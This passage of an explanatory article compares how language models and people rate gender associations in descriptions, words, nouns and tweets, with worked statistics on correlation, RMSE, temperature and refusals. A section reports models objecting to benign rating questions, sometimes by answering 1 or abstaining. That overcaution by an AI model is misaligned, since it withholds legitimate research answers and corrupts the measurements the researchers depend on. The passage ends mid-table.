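Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.669 across the three genders. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest average, 0.173, and its correlation for non-binary people was slightly negative. Proprietary models had only a small advantage over open ones. Many models scored at or above the level of a typical rater, but that level is well below the ceiling, as the example shows.

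The scores seem to come from about 190 descriptions rather than all 316. Wan and colleagues refer to a test set, and the significance values in their table fit that number. A correlation of 0.63 over 190 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.71, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one matches human ratings better than another.

According to the paper, models' ratings match people's less well for men than for women or non-binary people. But in the detailed figures, which cover nine of the models, the correlation is lowest for non-binary people in every model. GPT-4o's correlation, for example, is 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people.

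The claim can still be true relative to the human reference values. Raters agreed most about women and least about non-binary people, so the ceiling is lowest for non-binary people. If the ceilings were 0.9 for men and 0.7 for non-binary people (invented figures), GPT-4o would reach 70% of the ceiling for men and 81% for non-binary people. I still wouldn't call that good alignment on non-binary people, because a low ceiling means the ratings contain little shared pattern to match.

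Another problem is that Wan and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each gender. A model whose ratings reflected only that brown eyes are common and violet eyes are rare would correlate somewhat with the human ratings for all three genders, without associating any description with a gender. A more direct test would be to subtract each description's rating for men from its rating for women and correlate those differences.

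Rater noise doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Wan and colleagues also trained several open models on part of the human ratings, and the best of them, a version of OLMo-2-7B, reached 0.764 on ratings held back from training. Without that training, the same model scored 0.66 for women, 0.47 for men and 0.30 for non-binary people. The comparison is rough because the test items differ, but the human averages contain patterns that models don't reproduce when simply prompted for a rating.

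### Why correlation and RMSE can disagree

Wan and colleagues also report the ordinary RMSE, which here measures how far a model's ratings are from the human averages. (The hospital study's modified version measures the distance from 4.) The two measures can favour different models, as in this invented example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
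| People's average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Model A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.45 | 1.41 |

Model A orders the items perfectly but rates everything two points too high. Model B gets the order mostly wrong but has a lower RMSE, because its ratings stay near the middle of the scale, which limits how large its errors can be.

The relation between the measures is exact. If r is the correlation and "spread" means standard deviation, then:

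RMSE² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × model's spread × people's spread × (1 − r)

Only the last term contains r. A model can therefore lower its RMSE just by moving its average rating closer to people's or by avoiding extreme numbers. A model with a correlation of 0.5 gets its lowest RMSE when its ratings are spread half as widely as the human averages. The models in this study favoured ratings from 3 to 5 and used 6 and 7 less often than people did.

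Instruction tuning shows the disagreement in real data. These are the figures for women:

| Model | RMSE, base | RMSE, tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.72 | 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.17 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

These four pairs give 12 comparisons across the three genders. RMSE fell in 11 of them, while the correlation rose in five, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Tuning mostly brought the models' ratings closer to people's without improving how well the models matched descriptions to genders.

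For non-binary people, five of the nine models had a higher RMSE than a program that answered 4 every time would. That program's RMSE would be at most about 1.7, because individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.71 around an average of 3.98, and averages vary less than individual ratings.

Other work points to the same difference between level and pattern. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether models rate texts more like a particular group when told to answer as a member of that group. The models' politeness ratings were initially too low, and the instruction tended to raise them, which improved the match. But only 5 of the 11 group profiles moved the ratings in the direction that group differed from the overall average.

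*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used a third measure, scoring models by how much probability they gave to the responses people actually chose. Base models scored higher than their tuned versions in almost every comparison, although the average differences were small. Whether tuning makes a model more like people therefore depends on whether the measure is the distance between ratings, their order or the probability of individual answers.

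### When a refusal becomes a rating

Some models' replies contained objections to the question instead of answers, such as that non-binary people can have any eye shape. Some of these replies had no rating, and others gave 1, the lowest rating, to signal disagreement. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash produced nearly all of these abstentions.

A 1 that means "I reject the question" looks exactly like a 1 that means "nobody would say this". Suppose that people's averages for five descriptions are 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and that a model would answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5:

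| What happens | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers all five | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| It refuses the last one, recorded as 1 | −0.49 | 1.82 |
| It refuses the last one, which is left out | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| It refuses all five, recorded as 1 | Undefined | 3.08 |

One refusal turns a strong positive correlation into a negative one and makes the RMSE almost six times as large. A single refusal among 190 items would have a much smaller effect, but models that refuse tend to do so repeatedly. If every answer is 1, the model's ratings don't vary, so the correlation can't be calculated.

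These 1s could look like ratings that no description suits a non-binary person, when the model had actually abstained. If they remained in the data, they could also explain part of the low correlations for non-binary people, but not all, because the base models rarely abstained and had low correlations for them too.

Leaving refusals out is better than counting them as 1, but the remaining answers may not be representative. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion as people with different backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8.1% of the white personas and 75% of those in the race category "Other", so dropping its refusals would remove some groups far more often than others. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) found that GPT-4V often refused gender-related tasks when researchers gave it a transgender or non-binary persona.

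*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, handles refusals sensibly. It excludes them, reports their number for each model and condition, and then repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that item. If the two analyses differ, the conclusion depends on how refusals are treated. In a gender prediction task, the refusal rate for each gender is itself a result and should be reported alongside the correlation.

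### Gender ratings of ordinary words

Physical descriptions are an unusual kind of item, and a broader test uses the Glasgow Norms, which are human ratings of 5,553 English words. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, asked people to rate each word on nine properties, including how pleasant, concrete and familiar it is. Another of these properties is gender association, rated from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). Earlier research had found that people see "cigar" and "guitar" as masculine and "flute" and "heaven" as feminine. In the new ratings, more positive words tended to be rated as more feminine.

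In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the same questions for seven of the properties. The models' ratings matched people's less well on gender and dominance (how much control a word makes one feel) than on the other five. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best overall, though the much smaller Gemma 2 9B also did well on gender. All eight models are now old, so the ranking of properties is more interesting than the scores.

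Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain the weak match on gender. Each word had about 33 gender ratings, and Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 with an older set of gender ratings for the 336 words in both. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.91, so their variance is 0.83. Even if individual raters' noise had a variance of 2, averaging 33 ratings would reduce it to 0.06, and the ceiling from Cumlin's formula would be about 0.96. *Stereotypically thinking*, a study of Polish and English nouns, also found high reliability for English femininity and masculinity ratings, with ICCs of 0.94 and 0.93.

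However, the raters came from the University of Glasgow community, 72% of them were women, and their average age was about 22. High reliability means only that similar raters would give similar answers. A model may match their ratings poorly because it learned from text by a much wider range of people.

Conde and colleagues also recommend reporting both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. Pearson's, the usual one, gives most weight to items far from the average. Spearman's uses only the rank order, so a difference between 4.01 and 4.02 can count as much as one between 5 and 6. The difference matters for gender because most words are close to neutral. A model that rates the few strongly gendered words correctly but orders the neutral ones at random could have a high Pearson correlation and a much lower Spearman correlation.

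### Separating associations from scale habits

A model that rates a word as masculine may associate it with men, or it may just tend to give high numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated the two by having ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each. They used the Glasgow wording for gender. Their statistical model splits each rating into parts:

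rating = overall average + consensus about the word + model's bias + model's idiosyncrasy + random noise

The consensus is the part of the ratings that all the models share. Bias is a model's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than the other models do, such as rating every word one point more masculine. Idiosyncrasy is a model's stable deviation on particular words, such as consistently rating "guitar" as more masculine than the other models do and "frog" as more feminine.

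Model idiosyncrasy accounted for 34.0% of the variance in gender ratings, the largest share for any of the 14 properties. The average share was 16.9%, and the share for pleasantness was 4.8%. Models therefore differ much more in which words they rate as masculine or feminine than in which they rate as pleasant, so a gender association found in one model is weak evidence that another model has it.

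Part of the 34% may come from the words themselves. If most words are neutral, their gender ratings vary little from word to word, so disagreements between models make up a larger share of the total variation. The human ratings in Glasgow also varied little from word to word.

The bias part doesn't affect correlation, since adding a point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, but RMSE includes it in full. Idiosyncrasy affects both measures, and it can move a model's ratings away from the human average even when the model generally uses the scale as people do.

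The idiosyncrasies are stable across repeated answers to the same prompt, and Kriegmair and Wulff could partly predict a model's deviations on one property from its deviations on the other 13. But they used only one wording for each property, so a model's unusual rating for "guitar" might disappear if the question were phrased differently or the word appeared in a sentence. They also leave open whether the idiosyncrasies affect what models do outside a rating task.

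## Comparing the spread of answers

An average doesn't show how much individual answers differ. If half of a group calls a noun male and the other half calls it female, the average is as neutral as it would be if everyone answered "neither". A model that always answers "neither" would match the average of both groups but behave like only the second. Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) compared individual answers in *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics* and found that people and models with similar overall results had answered quite differently.

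### Thirty-three answers for each noun

The items were 116 German noun phrases for people, such as *die Aushilfe* (temporary staff), which is grammatically feminine but can refer to a worker of any gender. Each of the 132 participants saw 29 of the phrases and labelled the person each one describes as male, female or neither, which gave 33 answers per phrase. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 labelled every phrase 33 times. Participants and models also rated the strength of the association from 1 to 5 whenever they chose "male" or "female".

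These are the numbers of nouns for which each label got the most votes:

| Most frequent label | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 39 | 31 | 36 | 111 |
| Neither | 65 | 69 | 67 | 0 |
| Female | 11 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| Tie | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two larger models' answers were spread much like people's, and GPT-4o's labels also matched people's most closely noun by noun. Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost every noun male. This makes it more plausible that its high score in the French hospital study came from a tendency to give extreme answers, although that study used a different task and language.

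A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. A noun with 17 votes for "male" and 16 for "neither" gets the same label as one with 33 votes for "male". Lang and colleagues therefore calculated the agreement for each noun, using a standard formula:

agreement = sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all labels ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers and nⱼ is the number that chose label j. The result is the probability that two answers picked at random from the set are the same. For 33 answers split 20, 10 and 3, it is:

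(20 × 19 + 10 × 9 + 3 × 2) ÷ (33 × 32) = 476 ÷ 1,056 ≈ 0.45

Unanimous answers score 1, and an even split of 11, 11 and 11 scores 0.31, so an agreement score of 0.45 is fairly low. The noun with the tied vote, *Scheusal* (beast), got 14 votes for "male", 14 for "neither" and 5 for "female", which gives a score of 0.36.

People all agreed on only two nouns, calling *Gangster* male and *Lebewesen* (living being) neither. The models gave 33 identical answers for most nouns, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for all but one. When a model's answers varied, they were nearly always split between "neither" and one gender. The models gave both "male" and "female" labels to the same noun in only three cases, while people gave several nouns all three labels.

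The strength ratings also varied more among people than among models. People and models both averaged about 4 out of 5, but the standard deviation was 1.17 for people, 0.78 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.5 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only people used the whole scale. These models rarely gave low ratings, whereas the models that rated physical descriptions tended to stay near the middle.

### How much of this comes from the temperature setting

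Lang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 to make the results reproducible. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the temperature controls how it picks one. At 1, it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Lower settings favour the most likely answer, and at 0 the model should pick it every time.

Suppose a model gives "neither" a probability of 0.6, "male" 0.3 and "female" 0.1. For temperatures above 0, one raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the splits to expect from 33 runs:

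| Temperature | Neither | Male | Female | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 0.36 |

If 33 people had split 20, 10 and 3 on this noun, the model's probabilities would match theirs almost exactly, yet at temperature 0 the model would give the same label every time. That setting should therefore produce the perfect agreement found in the German study, so the agreement is weak evidence of how certain the models were. A better test would compare the model's probability for each label with the share of people who chose it.

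In practice, some variation remains at temperature 0, because OpenAI's service doesn't always return the same answer to the same request. The nouns on which GPT-4o's label varied are probably those for which two labels were almost equally probable, since small differences between runs are most likely to change the label in those cases.

Would a higher temperature have made the models as varied as people? Evidence from other tasks suggests that it depends on the model. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared the first words that people and models associate with 490 English cue words. With 100 answers per cue, the average number of different answers was:

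| Source | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The figure for people is the same in both columns because temperature applies only to the models. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen generated it every time at temperature 1. The two smaller models came closer to human variety at temperature 2, but many of their extra answers were words that people rarely or never gave.

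In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) found something similar with ratings. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the ability of a person described in a sentence containing "even" or "only". At temperature 1, the model gave the maximum of 5 to every sentence with "only", while people averaged 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, the model's answers hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 2.

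Models' answers aren't always more uniform than people's. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had people and models associate names with words from Standard Dutch and from Straattaal, a way of speaking linked with urban youth. More than half of the participants gave fully stereotypical answers, while the models' answers varied with the word and the prompt. The participants may have noticed that the words came from two categories and followed one rule throughout. If so, the spread of answers depends partly on how easily people can see what a task is about.

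### Different wordings and repeated runs

The German study also used a single prompt, so its repeated runs couldn't show how much the answers depend on the wording. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested this with six open models and physical attributes such as a moustache. In one task, they prompted the models for either the "word" or the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind. They measured how much the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" changed between prompts, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Most models averaged about 0.5.

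Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The German prompt names both genders and offers "neither", so it may have had a similar effect on the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive to wording than the other five, which fits its failure to use "neither" in the German task. Gao and Kreiss also found that forcing a model to choose tends to exaggerate bias compared with its probabilities. For example, a model that assigns "he" a 55% probability can answer "he" every time.

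Using many prompts would give a better picture of the model, but the runs still wouldn't be a sample of people. If 20 of 33 randomly chosen German speakers answer "neither", one can estimate that about 61% of German speakers would do so, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Surveying more people would narrow that margin. Thirty-three runs of GPT-4o give information only about GPT-4o with that prompt and those settings, and even 3,300 runs wouldn't show how the next model would answer. Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that treating runs as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes results look more precise than they are.

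The German study has a sample of only three for claims about language models in general. Adding more models helps, but models may resemble one another more than people do. In *StereoTales* (2026), models typically agreed with one another more than human annotators did when rating how harmful stereotypes are.

People's answers vary for reasons that repeated runs of a model don't reproduce. Lang and colleagues suggest that people have encountered different pop stars, or care about different ones, and so associate the words with different genders. Some of the disagreement may also be related to the participants' own gender. Some may come from indecision, since the same person might choose "male" today and "neither" next week. Each participant labelled a noun only once, so the study can't separate lasting differences between people from indecision. Asking the same people again a few weeks later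 would separate the two.

The difference matters because the study's practical purpose was to find out whether models can help choose words for experiments. GPT-4o's majority labels seem good enough for a first selection of nouns. But a researcher who used its 33 answers to decide how many participants to recruit would assume far too little variation and probably recruit too few.

### What I see and what women or men would see

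In a different kind of comparison, people guess how others would answer. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) used eight works of abstract art and four inkblots from the Rorschach psychological test. These images have no agreed meaning, so neither people nor models can simply repeat a familiar stereotype about them.

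In the first task, 300 people each looked at four of the images and gave three objects, three concepts and one feeling that came to mind. The researchers call these first-order answers. Another 300 people gave second-order answers, which were guesses about what women and men would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B Vision did both tasks. For the first-order answers, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a man or a woman.

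To measure how different the women's and men's answers were, Zhao and colleagues gave each set of seven words to a language model and asked which gender it came from. Both models served as classifiers. An accuracy of 50% is what guessing would achieve, and 100% would mean that the classifier could always tell the two apart. The results for gender were:

| Answers | GPT-4o mini as classifier | Llama as classifier |
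|---|---|---|
| People, first-order | 53.8% | 48.9% |
| People, second-order | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, first-order | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, second-order | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama, first-order | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama, second-order | 90.4% | 79.5% |

Women and men saw much the same things in the images, but people expected differences between them, and the models predicted even sharper ones. Zhao and colleagues placed the answers on a map where words with similar meanings are close together. People's guesses about groups stayed near their own answers, while the models' guesses fell elsewhere. The researchers conclude that people mildly exaggerate small differences that exist, whereas models make up differences unrelated to their own answers. They call the second pattern "stereotype hallucination".

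The contrast is less clear for gender. When GPT-4o mini was the classifier, its accuracy on people's answers rose by 21 points between the two tasks, which is more than a mild increase. There was also almost no first-order difference to exaggerate, so people must have invented much of the difference too. GPT-4o mini's guesses were only 7 to 10 points easier to classify than people's, although Llama's were about 16 points easier.

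Another weakness is that the classifiers can only detect differences that they themselves associate with gender. If women saw more birds than men did, but a classifier didn't link birds with women, it would miss the difference. A model may also detect its own stereotypes especially easily, but that can't be the main explanation here, since both classifiers separated Llama's guesses most easily.

The second-order survey also pushed people to exaggerate gender differences. Its instructions included the false claim that research had found significant differences between women's and men's associations, and each person had to answer for both groups. Wan and colleagues did not have each person answer for both groups in their study of physical descriptions. The models received the same second-order instructions as people, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the size of the gender differences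 probably depends on the instructions.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's at all four temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1. To see whether more personal information would help, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a participant's answers to three images and asked it to predict that person's answers to a fourth. Its answers became more varied but still fell short of human variety. The researchers only added the participant's answers to the prompt, although the abstract describes this as fine-tuning. The abstract also says that the hallucinated stereotypes persisted, but the researchers ran this test only for the first-order task, which leaves open whether those stereotypes would persist.

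The study tested only two small models, both released in 2024, so it doesn't show whether today's much stronger models would make the same mistake. Other work makes the result more believable, at least for older models. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), three versions of GPT-3.5 produced different opinions for women and men even on plainly true or false claims, such as "A circle is round". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar exaggeration for politics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in simulated people's answers.

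### Word associations and stronger stereotypes in people

In contrast, *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) found stronger gender stereotypes in people's word associations than in those of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku.

The human data came from a large project in which people wrote the first three words that came to mind when they saw a cue word. The project covered about 12,000 cues, with 100 people per cue. The models did the same task 100 times per cue. The researchers turned each set of answers into a network that connects each cue to its answers with lines. A line is stronger if more people or model runs gave that answer.

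The researchers then measured how closely two words are connected by simulating how one thought leads to another. The simulation starts with a quantity called activation at one word, say 100 units at "woman". At each step, the word keeps half and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the lines connecting them. If "woman" had lines of strength 30 to "man", 15 to "mother" and 5 to "gentle", those words would receive 30, 15 and 5 units. Each would then pass on half of what it received, and so on. After a fixed number of steps, the researchers recorded how much activation had reached each word.

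They repeated this for five pairs of starting words, such as woman/man and mother/father, and looked at 50 adjectives. Of these, 25 were stereotypically female, such as "gentle" and "nagging", and 25 were stereotypically male, such as "ambitious" and "greedy". If "gentle" received more activation from "woman" than from "man", that counted as a stereotype. The five word pairs gave 125 differences in activation for each gender.

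All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest overall in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. Female and male stereotypes were almost equally strong in the human network. Female stereotypes were stronger than male ones in Mistral's and Haiku's networks, while male stereotypes were stronger in Llama 3's.

The human network's effect was the strongest in the sense that its differences were the most consistent in direction, with larger ones counting for more. The differences weren't necessarily bigger, because the effect size comes from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks them instead of using their actual size. Doubling every difference would leave the result unchanged. The word pair feminine/masculine also makes the measure partly circular, since "masculine" is close in meaning to some of the adjectives. In all four networks, "masculine" had strong links to many male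 adjectives, while "father" had weak ones.

The spread of answers affects this method too. The researchers deleted every association that only one person or model run had produced. People give many one-off answers, so this step removed much of the variation between them and left the shared associations, where one would expect to find stereotypes. Haiku's answers had the opposite problem, in that they varied too little. Its network had an average of 8 lines per word, compared with 26 for people, so activation had fewer routes to the adjectives. A small network can't fully explain weaker stereotypes, because Llama 3's network was larger than the human one and still contained weaker stereotypes overall.

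Another weakness of the model data is that the prompt may have encouraged predictable answers. As reproduced in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), it included a worked example that answered "sea" with "water, beach, sun". Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that nobody reported the temperature. At a low temperature, 100 runs may yield only one or two different answers per cue, which would leave weaker associations out of the network.

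### How the task can reverse the result

The inkblot study and the network study measured different things, so their results don't conflict. The inkblot task was to describe differences between women and men, and any difference a classifier could detect counted, including newly invented ones. The word-association task in the network study didn't involve comparing the genders, and its score covered only 50 adjectives that earlier research had identified as stereotypical. A model could have weaker links between "woman" and "gentle" than people do and still produce sharper contrasts when asked what women and men see in an inkblot.

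The same models can give different results in different tasks. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about whether women or men more often do 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models' answers to the same question broadly followed the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. When the models wrote film scripts and other media about someone doing the same tasks, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Outside the United States, the shift was much smaller and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English.

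The people in that study answered the survey but were not asked to write a script. Film and television have roughly three male characters for every female one. So although the models' scripts favour men compared with the survey answers, they may not do so compared with scripts written by people.

The choice of statistic matters as well, especially when models' answers vary little. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had six models fill in a personality questionnaire about a job candidate, knowing only the candidate's sex and that the company had decided to hire them. They measured the gap between female and male candidates with Cohen's d:

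d = difference between the averages ÷ average standard deviation

Claude Opus 4.5, prompted in Korean, had a d of 2.04 for emotionality, five times the Korean human figure of 0.41. Because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a model with very uniform answers can have a large d even if the gap is small. For example, a hypothetical gap of 0.2 points gives a d of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a d of 2 if it is 0.1. Uniform answers may explain part of Claude's high figure. The human figures also come from women and men rating their own personalities, so they don't measure how strongly people stereotype others. The models' results varied widely, and of the 24 combinations of model and language, seven had a larger gap than any of the 48 countries in the human data, while ten had a smaller gap than any of them.

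The scale of measurement can even reverse a result within one set of numbers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models gave a probability for either a man or a woman. The study estimated the answers of those who most strongly condemned someone else for judging the two differently:

| | Man | Woman | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
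| People | 91.6% | 81.4% | about 10 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 96.1% | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The gap in percentage points is three times as large for people as for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the larger odds ratio, though, because its probabilities are so close to 100% that a small gap means a big change in the odds. The GPT-4o figures are an extrapolation, since none of its answers condemned the other person that strongly.

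## Checking human and model guesses against reported gender

When a text's author has reported a gender, researchers can check guesses against it, which they can't do for nouns or physical descriptions. They can measure how often people and a model guess correctly, and which gender each misjudges more often. They can also test whether people and the model misjudge the same authors, and whether either relies too heavily on some cues.

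Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models guessed authors' demographics from their posts. Claude was right about race for 79% of the posts it answered, but 79% of the authors were white, so always answering "white" would have done as well. It correctly identified 96% of the white authors and did little better than chance on everyone else. Most gender prediction studies use roughly equal numbers of women and men, so the baseline is near 50%.

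### Twenty tweets and nine guesses

*Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) is the early study that set the method. It used 2,607 Twitter users who had stated their gender in other public profiles. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read 20 of a user's tweets, chose "male" or "female" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nine people judged each user, for two cents a guess. The researchers included some sets of tweets that stated the answer outright, and excluded anyone who got two of these wrong.

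Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the nine annotators was right for 85.8% of users. If nine annotators this accurate made independent errors, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. The ten-point gap comes from users whom most annotators misjudge. Adding annotators doesn't help with these users, and accuracy hardly rose after the fifth vote.

Unlike the French hospital items, these tweets were not neutralised. Annotators were most confident when a user mentioned family members or other people, and a tweet about "my husband" needs little interpretation. The 85.8% therefore reflects both explicit cues and guesses from stereotypes. People also need enough text to judge gender. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers guessed the gender of 300 reviewers from one review per reviewer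 and couldn't agree on 55 of them.

Flekova and colleagues compared the annotators with a simple classifier that counts words and gives each word a weight. It learned the weights from 11,196 users of known gender and was right for 82.9% of the 2,607 users. The annotators did slightly better, although they saw only 20 of a user's tweets at once and the classifier had 100.

The two kinds of guesser also erred in opposite directions:

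| | Men taken for women | Women taken for men |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine people | 16.5% | 11.7% |
| Word-count classifier | 14.6% | 19.6% |

Their accuracies differ by only three points, but a woman was much more likely to be misjudged by the classifier than by the annotators.

### How far the errors overlap

People and the classifier gave different answers for 13.6% of users, so they agreed on 86.4%. Part of that agreement is bound to happen, because two guessers who are usually right will usually agree. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

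0.858 × 0.829 + 0.142 × 0.171 ≈ 0.736

The chance-corrected overlap is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

(0.864 − 0.736) ÷ (1 − 0.736) ≈ 0.48

A value of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean identical ones.

The same figures imply that people and the classifier were both wrong about roughly 9% of users. With only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong, so the share both got wrong can be found by adding the two error rates, subtracting the disagreement rate and halving the result, or (14.2 + 17.1 − 13.6) ÷ 2. People alone were wrong about another 5% of users, and the classifier alone about another 8%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about only 2% or so.

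These figures are approximate because the printed tables don't quite match. The classifier labels 52.1% of users male in one table and 48.3% in another, though both tables are supposed to describe the same predictions.

An overlap of 0.48 could arise without shared stereotypes, because some users write about topics that are more common among the other gender, and any guesser will find them hard to classify. The overlap also depends on how many annotators vote. Pairs of single annotators agreed 70.0% of the time, which gives an overlap of only about 0.18 by the same calculation, since each person makes individual errors that a majority vote removes. A language model would probably overlap less with a single annotator than with a majority vote of nine.

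When humans and models make different errors, combining their guesses can improve accuracy. Flekova and colleagues combined the share of "female" votes with the classifier's answer and reached 87.7%. Always picking the correct guess when the two disagreed would have reached about 91%.

### Did people give the cues too much weight?

To find out what misled the annotators, Flekova and colleagues sorted words into 1,000 topics and used partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things go together when a third is held constant. Here the two things are a cue, such as how often a user writes about sport, and the share of the nine guesses that were "female". The third is reported gender. If CG is the correlation between cue and guesses, CR the correlation between cue and reported gender, and GR the correlation between guesses and reported gender, then:

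partial correlation = (CG − CR × GR) ÷ √((1 − CR²) × (1 − GR²))

Every cue the researchers list was more common among the gender that annotators associated with it. Men tweeted more about sport, politics, business and technology, and women more about beauty, feelings, shopping and housework. But the cues still correlated with annotators' guesses after the researchers controlled for reported gender. They concluded that annotators relied on accurate stereotypes but exaggerated them. Joy also led annotators to guess "female", and anger and fear led them to guess "male", more often than the data justified.

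The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from a partial correlation. Suppose that 60% of men and 20% of women tweet about sport, and that a guesser knows nothing else about them. The guesser does best by answering "male" for everyone who tweets about sport and "female" for everyone else, which is right 70% of the time. Within each gender, the guess still depends entirely on sport. The partial correlation is therefore perfect, even though the guesser has used the cue as well as possible.

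A better test holds the guesses constant instead. If annotators make too much of beauty words, then among users with the same number of "female" votes, those who use more beauty words should be men more often. In terms of the correlations, a cue has too much weight if CR is weaker than CG × GR, and too little if it is stronger. The paper's tables don't give GR, but their figures fit a value of 0.75 closely. (They fit if the "controlled" column holds standardised regression coefficients, which have the same sign as partial correlations but are smaller here.) Ignoring plus and minus signs, some of the topics come out like this:

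| Words in the topic | CG | CR | CG × 0.75 | Weight given by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretty, beautiful, gorgeous | 0.416 | 0.348 | 0.312 | Too little |
| cry, heart, smile | 0.331 | 0.288 | 0.248 | Too little |
| players, teams, athletes | 0.370 | 0.284 | 0.278 | About right |
| nation, rally, supporters | 0.372 | 0.281 | 0.279 | About right |
| guns, riot, soldiers | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.188 | Too much |

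By this test, annotators relied slightly too much on weapons as a cue and, if anything, too little on beauty and feelings. The underuse may not be real, because annotators saw only 20 of each user's tweets and cues in the others couldn't affect their guesses. Still, the study is much better evidence that people's stereotypes about tweets get the direction of gender differences right than that people exaggerate those differences.

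Asking people for estimates is a more direct way to measure exaggeration. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) does this for political groups, comparing where members place themselves on a scale with where other people and models expect them to be. It uses this formula:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average

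If γ is above 0, the prediction exaggerates a real difference. For example, if the real averages are 5 and 3 and γ is 0.5, people will expect the first group to average 6. The same approach would work for gender, but it might not find exaggeration, since people's estimates of the gender split in occupations understate the real imbalance.

### Training on perceived gender

Flekova and colleagues also tested what happens when human guesses stand in for the truth. They trained two classifiers on the same 260,700 tweets by the same 2,607 users. One learned from reported gender and the other from the annotators' majority votes. They then tested both against the reported gender of more than 11,000 other users:

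| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Men taken for women | Women taken for men |
|---|---|---|---|
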